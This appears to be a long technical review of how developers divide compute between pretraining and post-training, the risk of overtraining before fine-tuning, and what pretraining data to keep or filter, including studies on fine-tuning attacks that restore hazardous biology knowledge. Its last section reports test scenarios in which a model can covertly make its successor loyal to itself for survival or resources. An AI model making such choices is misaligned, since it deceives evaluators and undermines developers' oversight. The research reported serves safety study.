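The chess team repeated part of the study in mathematics. It pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, saved 14 checkpoints starting at 10 billion tokens, and applied the same SFT and RL to each. As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. This supports the form of the law for ordinary text. However, the experiment used only one model size and didn't look for the best compute split, so it doesn't support the 20–28% range.

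Current models are also far larger. The biggest model in *DeepSeek-V4* uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Pretraining it took about $10^{25}$ FLOPs by the $6NT$ rule, roughly 10,000 times the largest budget the chess team considered.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study, casts doubt on whether the RL share keeps rising. It simplifies each stage enough to analyse it mathematically. In this model, pretraining finds the useful directions in unlabelled data, and fine-tuning then trains a simple classifier to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision but uses some wrong labels, while RL rewards the classifier only when every decision is right.

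This makes RL slow to start. Raising accuracy per decision from 50% to 80% raises the chance of getting all six decisions in a series right from 1.6% to 26%, so a little SFT first makes rewards far more common. A similar effect appeared in a real 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on grade-school maths, where performance under RL without prior SFT initially stayed near zero.

In Patel and colleagues' calculations, pretraining always received the largest share of compute. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose and then fell, because longer SFT also improved the accuracy that RL could reach. This may be consistent with the chess results, since the chess team gave every model the same SFT and didn't test whether extra compute would have helped more there. Patel and colleagues also found that noisier SFT labels make a larger RL share worthwhile, which seems likely to hold for real models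 too. Their exact percentages are less useful, since each part of their model has a single layer and fine-tuning never changes what pretraining learned.

There may be no general law for dividing compute between pretraining and post-training. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two video games and accurately predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. But in one of the games, Craftax, the best model size didn't grow steadily with the compute budget. They argue that scaling laws don't exist for every RL environment. They also had to replace the average game score, which didn't extrapolate well, with a rating based on which agent did better on each level. These agents had no pretraining, so the study is evidence about how predictable RL is, not about how to divide compute.

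### Spending the budget within post-training

Once a developer has set aside compute for RL, it can buy more attempts at each problem, more problems in each batch or more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, compared these options in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. They measured compute as the total number of attempts,

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in a batch, $n$ the number of attempts at each problem and $M$ the number of updates.

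The best number of attempts per problem, $n$, rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already solved 30–60% of the time, 512 attempts worked best at the largest budgets, and raising $n$ to 2,048 brought no further benefit. On problems that it solved at most 6% of the time, the best $n$ was smaller. Many attempts in this harder set went to problems that the model never solved, and it learned nothing from them, so it was better to use the compute for more frequent updates on the problems it could sometimes solve.

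The number of problems in a batch mattered less. On the easier set, changing it moved the score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing the number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing $n$ to suit the budget, using the smallest batch of problems that keeps training stable and putting the rest of the budget into updates.

Many recipes use far fewer attempts. Khatri and colleagues made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems in a batch. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B, used the same numbers. Sixteen attempts per problem may be too few for a long run, although the best number also depends on the model and the size of the problem set.

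Scoring the answers can take a large part of the budget as well. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides RL compute into writing answers, scoring them and updating the model. When simple rules scored the answers, a 3-billion-parameter model earned the highest training reward with about 72% of compute going to updates. With a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning, the best share for updates was about 44%, partly because running that network used compute.

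Scoring with the process reward model took more compute but made little difference to the final answers. On 500 maths questions, the best model trained with the process reward model scored 71.4%, and the best one trained only on whether the final answer was correct scored 70.8%. The standard error on a test of this size is about 2 points. Both models used the setting with the most updates, so the split that maximised the training reward didn't always give the best answers. The experiments allowed only two attempts per problem, which makes them hard to compare with those of Cheng and colleagues.

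Developers who pay people to write or compare answers can spend more on labour than on compute. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, estimate that a human-annotated example costs \$0.50 to \$1, while training on it costs at most \$0.0003 in their experiments. They divided budgets of up to 15,000 examples between SFT and a later stage of DPO or RL, and tested the models on maths, instruction-following, summarisation and helpfulness.

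For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the splits that came within 10% of the best score usually spanned 55–75% of the possible range. Splits that worked for small models also tended to work for larger ones, up to 14 billion parameters. A low-compute trial on a small model can therefore rule out bad splits. It is less useful for finding the best one, because a 10% tolerance is wide. If the best split scores 80%, one that scores 72% is still within it.

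### What developers have spent

In published recipes, almost all tokens go to pretraining and midtraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues collected the figures for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 from the developers' reports. The K2-Horizon figures are for its largest model and count only SFT in the post-training column.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
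| SmolLM3 (3B) | 8T tokens | 3.2T | 37.5B | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 5.93T | 150B | 45B | 0.7% |
| K2-Horizon (375B) | 15.1T | 1.9T | 330B | 1.9% |

Midtraining's share of all tokens varies much more than post-training's, from about 2% for Olmo 3 to 28% for SmolLM3. This is partly because developers count different things as midtraining. The SmolLM3 figure includes two later pretraining stages as well as training on long documents.

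Token counts understate post-training compute because a dataset doesn't include the text that a model writes during RL. *mSFT* (2026) estimates the FLOPs for each stage of OLMo 2 and finds that SFT accounted for only about 3% of post-training compute. Preference training and RL accounted for the rest.

GPU time gives a different picture again. Ettinger and colleagues report how long each stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took and how many GPUs it used, which gives these approximate totals:

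| Stage | GPU-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 40,700 | 71% |
| Midtraining and long-document training | 2,600 | 4% |
| SFT, DPO and the first RL run | Up to 9,200 | 16% |
| Extended RL run | 4,700 | 8% |

Post-training therefore took up to a quarter of the GPU time, although it accounts for less than 1% of the tokens in the 7-billion-parameter version's recipe. The 9,200 figure assumes that the whole cluster was busy for all nine days. RL also tends to use GPUs less efficiently than pretraining, so a 25% share of GPU time probably means a smaller share of FLOPs. A developer who uses the chess law to divide compute will probably need more GPU time for RL than its share of FLOPs suggests.

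The balance between post-training methods has also changed. OLMo 2 7B used about 939,000 SFT examples, from a version of the Tulu 3 mixture, and 367,000 preference pairs. Olmo 3 Think 32B used 2.25 million SFT examples and 200,000 preference pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model trained on about 2.9 million SFT examples, 150,000 preference pairs and 29,800 RL prompts. Instella-MoE reuses some of Olmo 3's data, so these recipes aren't independent evidence of a wider trend.

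DeepSeek provides one of the few public compute figures for large-scale RL. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with RL and no prior SFT, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. For comparison, training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens reportedly took 2.8 million GPU-hours and cost \$5.6 million (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025).

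OpenAI and xAI have disclosed how much their RL compute grew, but not its share of total training compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. If DeepSeek had used ten times as much RL compute for R1-Zero and kept pretraining the same, RL would have made up about 27% of the total. That would be close to the chess estimate for the 680-million-parameter model, but it doesn't show that any of these companies chose the best split.

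### Planning a split

All these laws predict task scores, such as the share of puzzles or maths problems a model solves. None of the studies offers a similar law for honesty, refusals or conduct under pressure. Wang and colleagues come closest by including helpfulness, which a reward model scored, but they didn't test safety.

Developers may also be able to use more of one training stage and less of another to shape a model's conduct. Li, Wichers and colleagues did this when they replaced many alignment chats with explanatory documents, but their result comes from a few Qwen models and isn't enough to set a budget. The best split for maths could easily be a poor one for safety, so a developer should run safety tests on every model it trains while choosing the split.

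A developer can estimate the two rates of improvement in task performance with a small trial. It can save several checkpoints from one pretraining run, give each the same SFT, and run RL on each for long enough to see how fast it improves. Comparing checkpoints at the same RL compute shows the gain from more pretraining, and the slope of each RL curve shows the gain from more RL. The ratio of these gains gives a starting point for the split. The trial should use the measure that matters in deployment, since pass@1 and pass@16 can favour different splits. It should also test more than one amount of SFT, given Patel and colleagues' results.

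A developer who starts from someone else's base model can't change its pretraining, but can make the same comparison with midtraining. Singhal and colleagues tested their coding model after 100 to 500 billion tokens of midtraining, with the same SFT each time. Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came in the first 100 billion tokens, although the score on a multilingual version kept rising up to 500 billion. On LoCoDiff, which tests whether a model can rebuild files exactly, the score before SFT rose from zero to 21.5% after 100 billion tokens, but only to 26.8% after 500 billion. By the FLOP estimates above, the last 400 billion tokens of midtraining used as much compute as 240 billion tokens of RL would. A developer who mainly cares about SWE-bench Verified should therefore test whether RL would be a better use of that compute.

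## How long to pretrain before fine-tuning suffers

Any plan for dividing compute assumes that extra pretraining does no harm. Developers often pretrain small models for much longer than is efficient for training, because small models cost less to run. A common rule puts the most efficient amount at about 20 tokens per parameter, but Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Base models usually keep improving at such lengths, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that they can also become harder to fine-tune, an effect the researchers call catastrophic overtraining.

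### The drop in OLMo-1B

Their main evidence comes from OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and public checkpoints from a 3-trillion-token pretraining run. They fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations meant to teach helpful and harmless behaviour, and chose the learning rate for each checkpoint that gave the best instruction-following.

After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall it was about as good as a fine-tuned checkpoint with half as much pretraining, even though the base model had kept improving on every benchmark.

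The damage depended on the task. When the team trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept rising with more pretraining. But the later checkpoints lost more of their other abilities, which a developer who tested only the new skill would have missed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they ended up worse than earlier checkpoints.

### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

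Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which can damage what the model learned in pretraining. Springer and colleagues argue that a change of the same size does more damage the longer a model has pretrained. They call this effect progressive sensitivity.

To test this, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random Gaussian noise to the weights. Because the noise is independent of any task, the damage it does is a simple measure of how fragile the weights are. For a fixed amount of noise, the rise in perplexity on web text grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens.

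As pretraining continues, the base model improves by less and less, while noise added to its weights does more and more damage. Suppose, using invented figures, that the base model's perplexity is 30, 27 and 26 after three increasing lengths of pretraining, and that noise adds 2, 3 and 6. The noisy model's perplexity is then 32, 30 and 32, so the middle length is best. If stronger noise did four times as much damage, the results would be 38, 39 and 50, and the shortest pretraining would be best. Larger changes to the weights therefore bring the turning point earlier.

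Fine-tuning the small models at fixed learning rates gave the same pattern. Higher rates changed the weights more, and the turning point came after fewer pretraining tokens. At high enough rates, even performance on the fine-tuning task got worse with enough pretraining.

Choosing a new learning rate for each checkpoint can keep longer pretraining from harming fine-tuning, but only if longer-pretrained models can learn the task at much lower rates. If the best rate stays the same as pretraining continues, both performance on the fine-tuning task and general ability eventually suffer. If the best rate falls slowly, performance on the task may keep improving while general ability declines. When the team tuned the rate for performance on the fine-tuning task, their 30-million-parameter models eventually lost general ability on four of six fine-tuning datasets and got worse at the task itself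 on two.

### A linear theory of the turning point

Springer and colleagues also analyse a network that only multiplies its input by two $d \times d$ matrices. In pretraining, it learns a set of features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ reduces the pretraining loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives noise another way to do damage. If the noise on each weight has variance $\gamma^2$, learning the feature changes the expected loss of the noisy network by about

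$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2.$$

Further pretraining starts to raise the loss when the next feature is weaker than $2d\gamma^2$. For example, if $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$, learning features of strength 2, 1 and 0.4 changes the loss by −3, −0.5 and +0.04, so the loss is lowest if pretraining stops after the second feature.

Fine-tuning similarly moves each learned feature from its pretrained strength $\sigma^{\text{pre}}$ towards the strength $\sigma^{\text{ft}}$ that the new task needs. This adds about $(\sigma^{\text{ft}} - \sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$ to the pretraining loss. Features the network hasn't learned stay at zero and add nothing. Learning one more feature is therefore harmful if the new task needs it at more than twice its pretrained strength.

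The team proves that overtraining is inevitable in this network if the new task differs enough from pretraining and nothing restrains fine-tuning. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays the turning point, but the network then learns the new task less well. The theory explains how overtraining could happen but gives no estimate of when a real language model would reach the turning point.

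### Too many tokens, or too low a learning rate?

The OLMo-1B result has a confound, which Springer and colleagues acknowledge. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, a practice called decay. The public checkpoints all came from one run, so the later ones had been trained on more tokens and also at lower learning rates.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that learning rate decay causes much of the problem by increasing sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards as the weights change. In plain gradient descent, a learning rate of $\eta$ keeps the sharpness near or below $2/\eta$, because large steps throw the model out of narrow valleys. Cutting the rate to a tenth raises that limit tenfold, so the model can settle in a narrower valley, where the same change to its weights does more damage.

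Nobody has proved that language models follow this rule exactly, since their training is noisier and uses more complex optimisers. But two open models, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, fit the general account. Their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues say this evidence is correlational.

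In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with and without learning rate decay, then searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. Without decay, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points below the best decayed model before supervised fine-tuning and 1.1 points above the best decayed model afterward. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained without decay on 2 trillion tokens went from 1.5 points behind to 0.7 points ahead. The gains are small, but the ranking also reversed when the team added midtraining.

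Compressing a model's weights to lower precision is another small change that can damage it. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that the error from compression rose sharply when the learning rate decayed. Runs of 10 billion and 100 billion tokens had about the same error after the learning rate decayed from a constant value.

A lower final learning rate can't be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, the rate fell to zero in every run, yet the models with more pretraining were more fragile. One possible reason is that their schedule stretched the decay over the whole run, so a model trained on 32 times as many tokens also spent 32 times as long at low rates. This makes it hard to separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of more time at low rates.

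Long training may also cause problems at a constant rate. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. They regularly tested how quickly a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually became slower to learn it, though this generally happened later in larger models. Three of the smaller models also slowed down when trained on the languages mixed together instead of in rotation.

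For a model with $P$ parameters, the slowdown began after about

$$1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Extended to larger models, this predicts a slowdown after about 1.8 trillion tokens at 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion at 7 billion. The 1-billion figure is not far from OLMo-1B's turning point, but the agreement may be luck. The largest model in the study had less than a third of a billion parameters, the effect was small, and learning a new language slowly is a different problem from forgetting old abilities.

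### When longer pretraining helps

Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B began to get worse at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. The result does not guarantee that a 7-billion-parameter model would avoid overtraining at 10 or 15 trillion tokens.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that more pretraining led to better performance after both SFT and reinforcement learning in chess and maths, which seems to conflict with the idea that longer pretraining harms fine-tuning. The maths comparison also avoids the main confound, because each checkpoint had its own learning-rate decay on 5 billion tokens. But its longest run was only 200 tokens per parameter, and the tests covered only the kind of task the model had trained on.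 The base model had also learned mostly from mathematical text, and under the linear theory, fine-tuning on data so similar to the pretraining data should do less damage.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of abilities. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on up to 320 billion tokens and fully decayed the learning rate in every run. Each model then went through the same midtraining, SFT and reinforcement learning, mostly on maths. As pretraining increased from 80 to 320 billion tokens, pass@16 rose from 45.4% to 49.0% on maths but fell from 65.3% to 62.6% on other reasoning tasks. But the single-attempt score on those other tasks rose slightly, so the fall in pass@16 is only weak evidence of overtraining.

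| Study and model | Longest pretraining, tokens per parameter | Effect of longer pretraining on the trained task | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-1B, instruction tuning | 3,000 | Worse after about 2,500 | Worse after about 2,500 |
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo 7B | 430 | No overtraining found | No overtraining found |
| Springer and colleagues, 30M | 4,300 | Eventually worse on 2 of 6 datasets | Eventually worse on 4 of 6 datasets |
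| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 1B, maths | 200 | Better | Not tested |
| Qi and colleagues, 1B | 320 | Better | Mixed |

Most of these results are compatible. The clearest damage appears in small models pretrained on thousands of tokens per parameter, and it often affects general ability before the fine-tuning task. Very large models usually have far fewer tokens per parameter, and the largest K2-Horizon model had about 40. Overtraining is therefore mainly a concern for developers who pretrain a small model for a long time and then fine-tune it on something quite different.

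### Making the base model less fragile

A developer may be able to keep the extra tokens and reduce the damage instead. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for small changes to the weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,$$

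where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the size of the change and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Halving the size of the change cuts the damage to a quarter, and halving the curvature cuts it in half.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) reduces the curvature. At each step, the optimiser moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours flatter regions, where nearby weights also work well.

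The team pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on code. When the models had learned the code equally well, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 after SAM pretraining and by 0.5 after standard pretraining. Only the standard models showed overtraining at any of the pretraining lengths the team tried. The replication is useful but not fully independent, because three of the researchers also worked on the original study.

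SAM roughly doubles the compute for each training step. Using it only for the last 10% of training, while the learning rate decayed, kept much of the benefit and added only about 10% to total compute. The researchers then used SAM for 50 billion tokens of midtraining on OLMo-2-1B, which had already been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting base model scored 42.9 on general benchmarks, compared with 43.2 after ordinary midtraining, but it forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on one maths dataset, 22% less after another and 35% less after general instructions. Forgetting didn't improve after fine-tuning on music data, and the researchers don't know why. They didn't test preference training or reinforcement learning.

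Simpler changes to pretraining helped too. Watts and colleagues found that higher peak learning rates and shorter learning-rate decay both reduced forgetting. In their 60-million-parameter models, decay over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but decay over the last 5% gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, can similarly make a base model worse but its fine-tuned version better.

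A developer who can't change the pretraining can still reduce forgetting by lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues compared models that had reached the same fine-tuning loss and found that those trained at lower rates had forgotten less. In their measurements, doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubled the improvement in the loss. Many small steps therefore reach the same loss while changing the representations less. The researchers recommend the lowest rate that still gives good results on the fine-tuning task.

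### A test for overtraining

To find out whether a particular model has this problem, a developer can compare several of its checkpoints.

1. Save checkpoints at widely spaced points in pretraining, including the end. If their learning rates differ, give a copy of each the same short decay, so that the comparison is mainly about the number of tokens.
2. Fine-tune every checkpoint on the same examples for the same number of steps, and repeat this over a wide range of learning rates. Yano and colleagues searched from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$.
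3. Test every resulting model on the trained task and on general abilities that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. Test the base checkpoints too, to see how much each one lost. If the fine-tuning is meant to teach safe behaviour, include refusals and conduct in unfamiliar situations, because the studies above mostly measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.
4. Set a minimum score for the trained task. For each checkpoint, find the model with the best general ability among those that reach it.
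5. Repeat the deciding runs with different random seeds, since a difference of 2 or 3 points can easily be noise.

Setting a minimum score matters because a single learning rate can make a good checkpoint look overtrained. The scores below are invented.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning rate | Trained task | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2T tokens | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 66 | 59 |
| 2T tokens | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 72 | 58 |
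| 3T tokens | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 72 | 60 |
| 3T tokens | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 73 | 55 |

At the higher rate, the later checkpoint has lost more general ability and seems overtrained. Choosing each checkpoint's rate by the trained task alone would lead to the same conclusion, because both checkpoints do better on that task at the higher rate. But if a score of 72 is good enough, the extra trillion tokens were worth having, because the later checkpoint can reach that score at the lower rate and keep a general score of 60, compared with 58 for the earlier one.

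If the later checkpoint is still worse at every suitable learning rate, the developer can use the earlier one. But it may be better to go back to a checkpoint from before the decay and try a shorter decay or SAM, since either would keep most of what the model learned from the extra tokens.

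## What the pretraining corpus should contain

A longer pretraining run usually needs more text, and some web text is abuse, technical detail that could help someone build a weapon, or stories about machines that turn on their makers. A base model learns to continue all of it, and the developer then has to deal with the result in post-training.

A developer who doesn't want the model to imitate certain text can remove it, keep it and rely on post-training to suppress it, or put it in context by labelling it, rewriting it or adding documents that describe better behaviour. Developers commonly remove toxic text, meaning insults, threats and slurs. The case against removal is also easiest to test on toxic text.

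### Toxic text can make detoxification easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4, a heavily filtered web corpus. Across the models, they raised the share of posts from 4chan, an unmoderated forum, to 5%, 10% and eventually 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture, using 20 to 26 billion tokens per model. To measure toxicity, they had the models continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a dataset about minority groups, and scored the output from 0 to 100 with an automatic tool.

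They also tried several ways of making the models less toxic. In one, they prompted the model for respectful output. In another, called steering, they found a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushed 30 of its attention heads away from that direction while the model generated text.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean pretraining | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
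| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model pretrained on some 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before any treatment and less toxic after every treatment, although the difference after SFT was small. When more than 10% of the pretraining data came from 4chan, toxicity after steering began to rise again, but it stayed below that of the clean model.

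Steering also damages a model's ordinary writing, and the strongest setting damaged the 4chan model more. Its loss on general web text rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison uses settings that do similar damage, and there the 4chan model was still much less toxic. With weak steering, it had a loss of 2.65 and a toxicity of 16.3, while the clean model with medium steering had a loss of 2.72 and a toxicity of 28.3.

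The proposed explanation is about how networks store concepts. A network has to represent more features than its internal state has dimensions, so their directions overlap. For a feature $i$ with direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, the team defines entanglement as the largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others. If toxicity had an entanglement of 0.8 with informal speech, moving the model one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units along the direction for informal speech. A developer could then remove only a little toxicity before the model started to write oddly.

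In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, the features that rarely appeared in training were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell as they became more common. Similarly, a model trained on a corpus with almost no toxic text might entangle toxicity with other concepts.

The evidence from the Olmo models is less direct, because the team didn't measure entanglement in them. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in a model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean model. But the 4chan model had more heads with high accuracy, which are the ones steering relies on.

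This result is better treated as an argument against removing almost all toxic text from a corpus. It is not advice to add 4chan, which Li, Chen and colleagues used because it is an extreme contrast to C4. They say that the right amount has to be found by experiment. The result also mostly concerns accidental rudeness. When an automated attack searched for prompts that would produce harmful answers, strong steering cut its success rate to 46% on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained with 10% 4chan data. With 200 prompts, chance could explain that difference.

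### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

A developer that keeps harmful text in the corpus can label it as harmful. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In the paper's best method, conditional training, an automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of code, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of text. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the "good" marker, and the model writes what would normally follow it.

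Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little loss of general ability. Filtering also made the output much better, but in two of the three tasks, avoiding personal information and following a Python style guide, it reduced general ability more than any other method tested.

The markers worked better when they were in the data throughout pretraining. The score on personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with markers from the start and 0.0018 with markers introduced halfway through. None of the methods made a model secure, though. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out bad text, it was still finding prompts that drew out worse text after ten rounds.

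Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, went further and rewrote the harmful text. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harm and treated each level differently:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained what was harmful and why. One page offered a postcard of a lynching with hardly any comment, and the new version is a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
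- Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and the other speaker refuses and gives a reason.
- The team turned those dialogues into articles on the ethics of the request, which they call moral education.
- They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. While writing, the model can then avoid any continuation that makes the tag likely to come next.

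They used these data to pretrain models with 1.7 billion parameters, then gave every model ordinary safety training. All the models then looked safe, with attack success rates near zero. The differences appeared after one more round of fine-tuning, this time on grade-school maths rather than safety.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
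| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it was never trained on any. That fits the toxicity study, but the safest pages are also less varied, which could be part of the cause. The rewritten pages raise a similar doubt, because Llama 3.1 8B had itself been through safety training, and the new models may have picked up some of its manner along with the context it supplied.

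Tags were much less useful when they appeared only in instruction tuning. In that case, the success rate after maths fine-tuning was about 30%, nearly four times the rate with tags in pretraining.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Removal looks like a poor policy so far, but the case for it may be stronger for technical knowledge than for toxic writing. Toxic writing doesn't require any particular knowledge, and a model can learn it from countless pages. Technical knowledge may come from a few documents, and a model that has never read them can't easily guess what they contain.

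In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, used only in midtraining, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute.

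The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but less sensitive biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they hid the list of options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

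Filtering had its biggest advantage when the researchers tried to restore the dangerous biology knowledge by fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added in post-training. The filtered models still had little of the knowledge after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous topics, failed quickly even when the fine-tuning data was Wikipedia text with no special connection to biology.

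Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. For a determined attacker, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very many. Finding good data may be harder, since building the WMDP tests and datasets reportedly cost more than \$200,000.

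The team also tried adding biology documents with deliberate errors. This was no better than filtering alone, and it often *raised* the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess well.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered for general harm, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models pretrained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team hypothesizes that filtering works for precise knowledge but fails for what they call propensities, such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests. This would explain why the studies seem to disagree, but nobody has tested both kinds of filtering side by side in large models.

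### The alignment prior

Whether an AI system deceives its developers also depends on its propensity to do so. But a base model doesn't have one fixed character. It can continue a text in the voice of a doctor, a pirate or an AI assistant, and each voice is based on what the training data says about such characters. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when asked to act as a given character. If most of the AIs in the corpus scheme against people, a model asked to play an AI may scheme too.

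To test this, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions that put the model in a difficult situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the new system share the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as survival or more resources. The team asked every question in eight forms, swapping the order of the options, because small models often favour whichever comes first.

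The study compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. The first was trained on ordinary data, starting from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. For the second, a blocklist that caught 9.3% of pretraining documents removed nearly all discussion of AI. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AIs behave badly for the third model and well for the fourth. These documents included mock research papers, news stories and film summaries. In each, an AI faces a situation like one of the test questions, chooses between two actions and explains why it rejected the other.

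| Base model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

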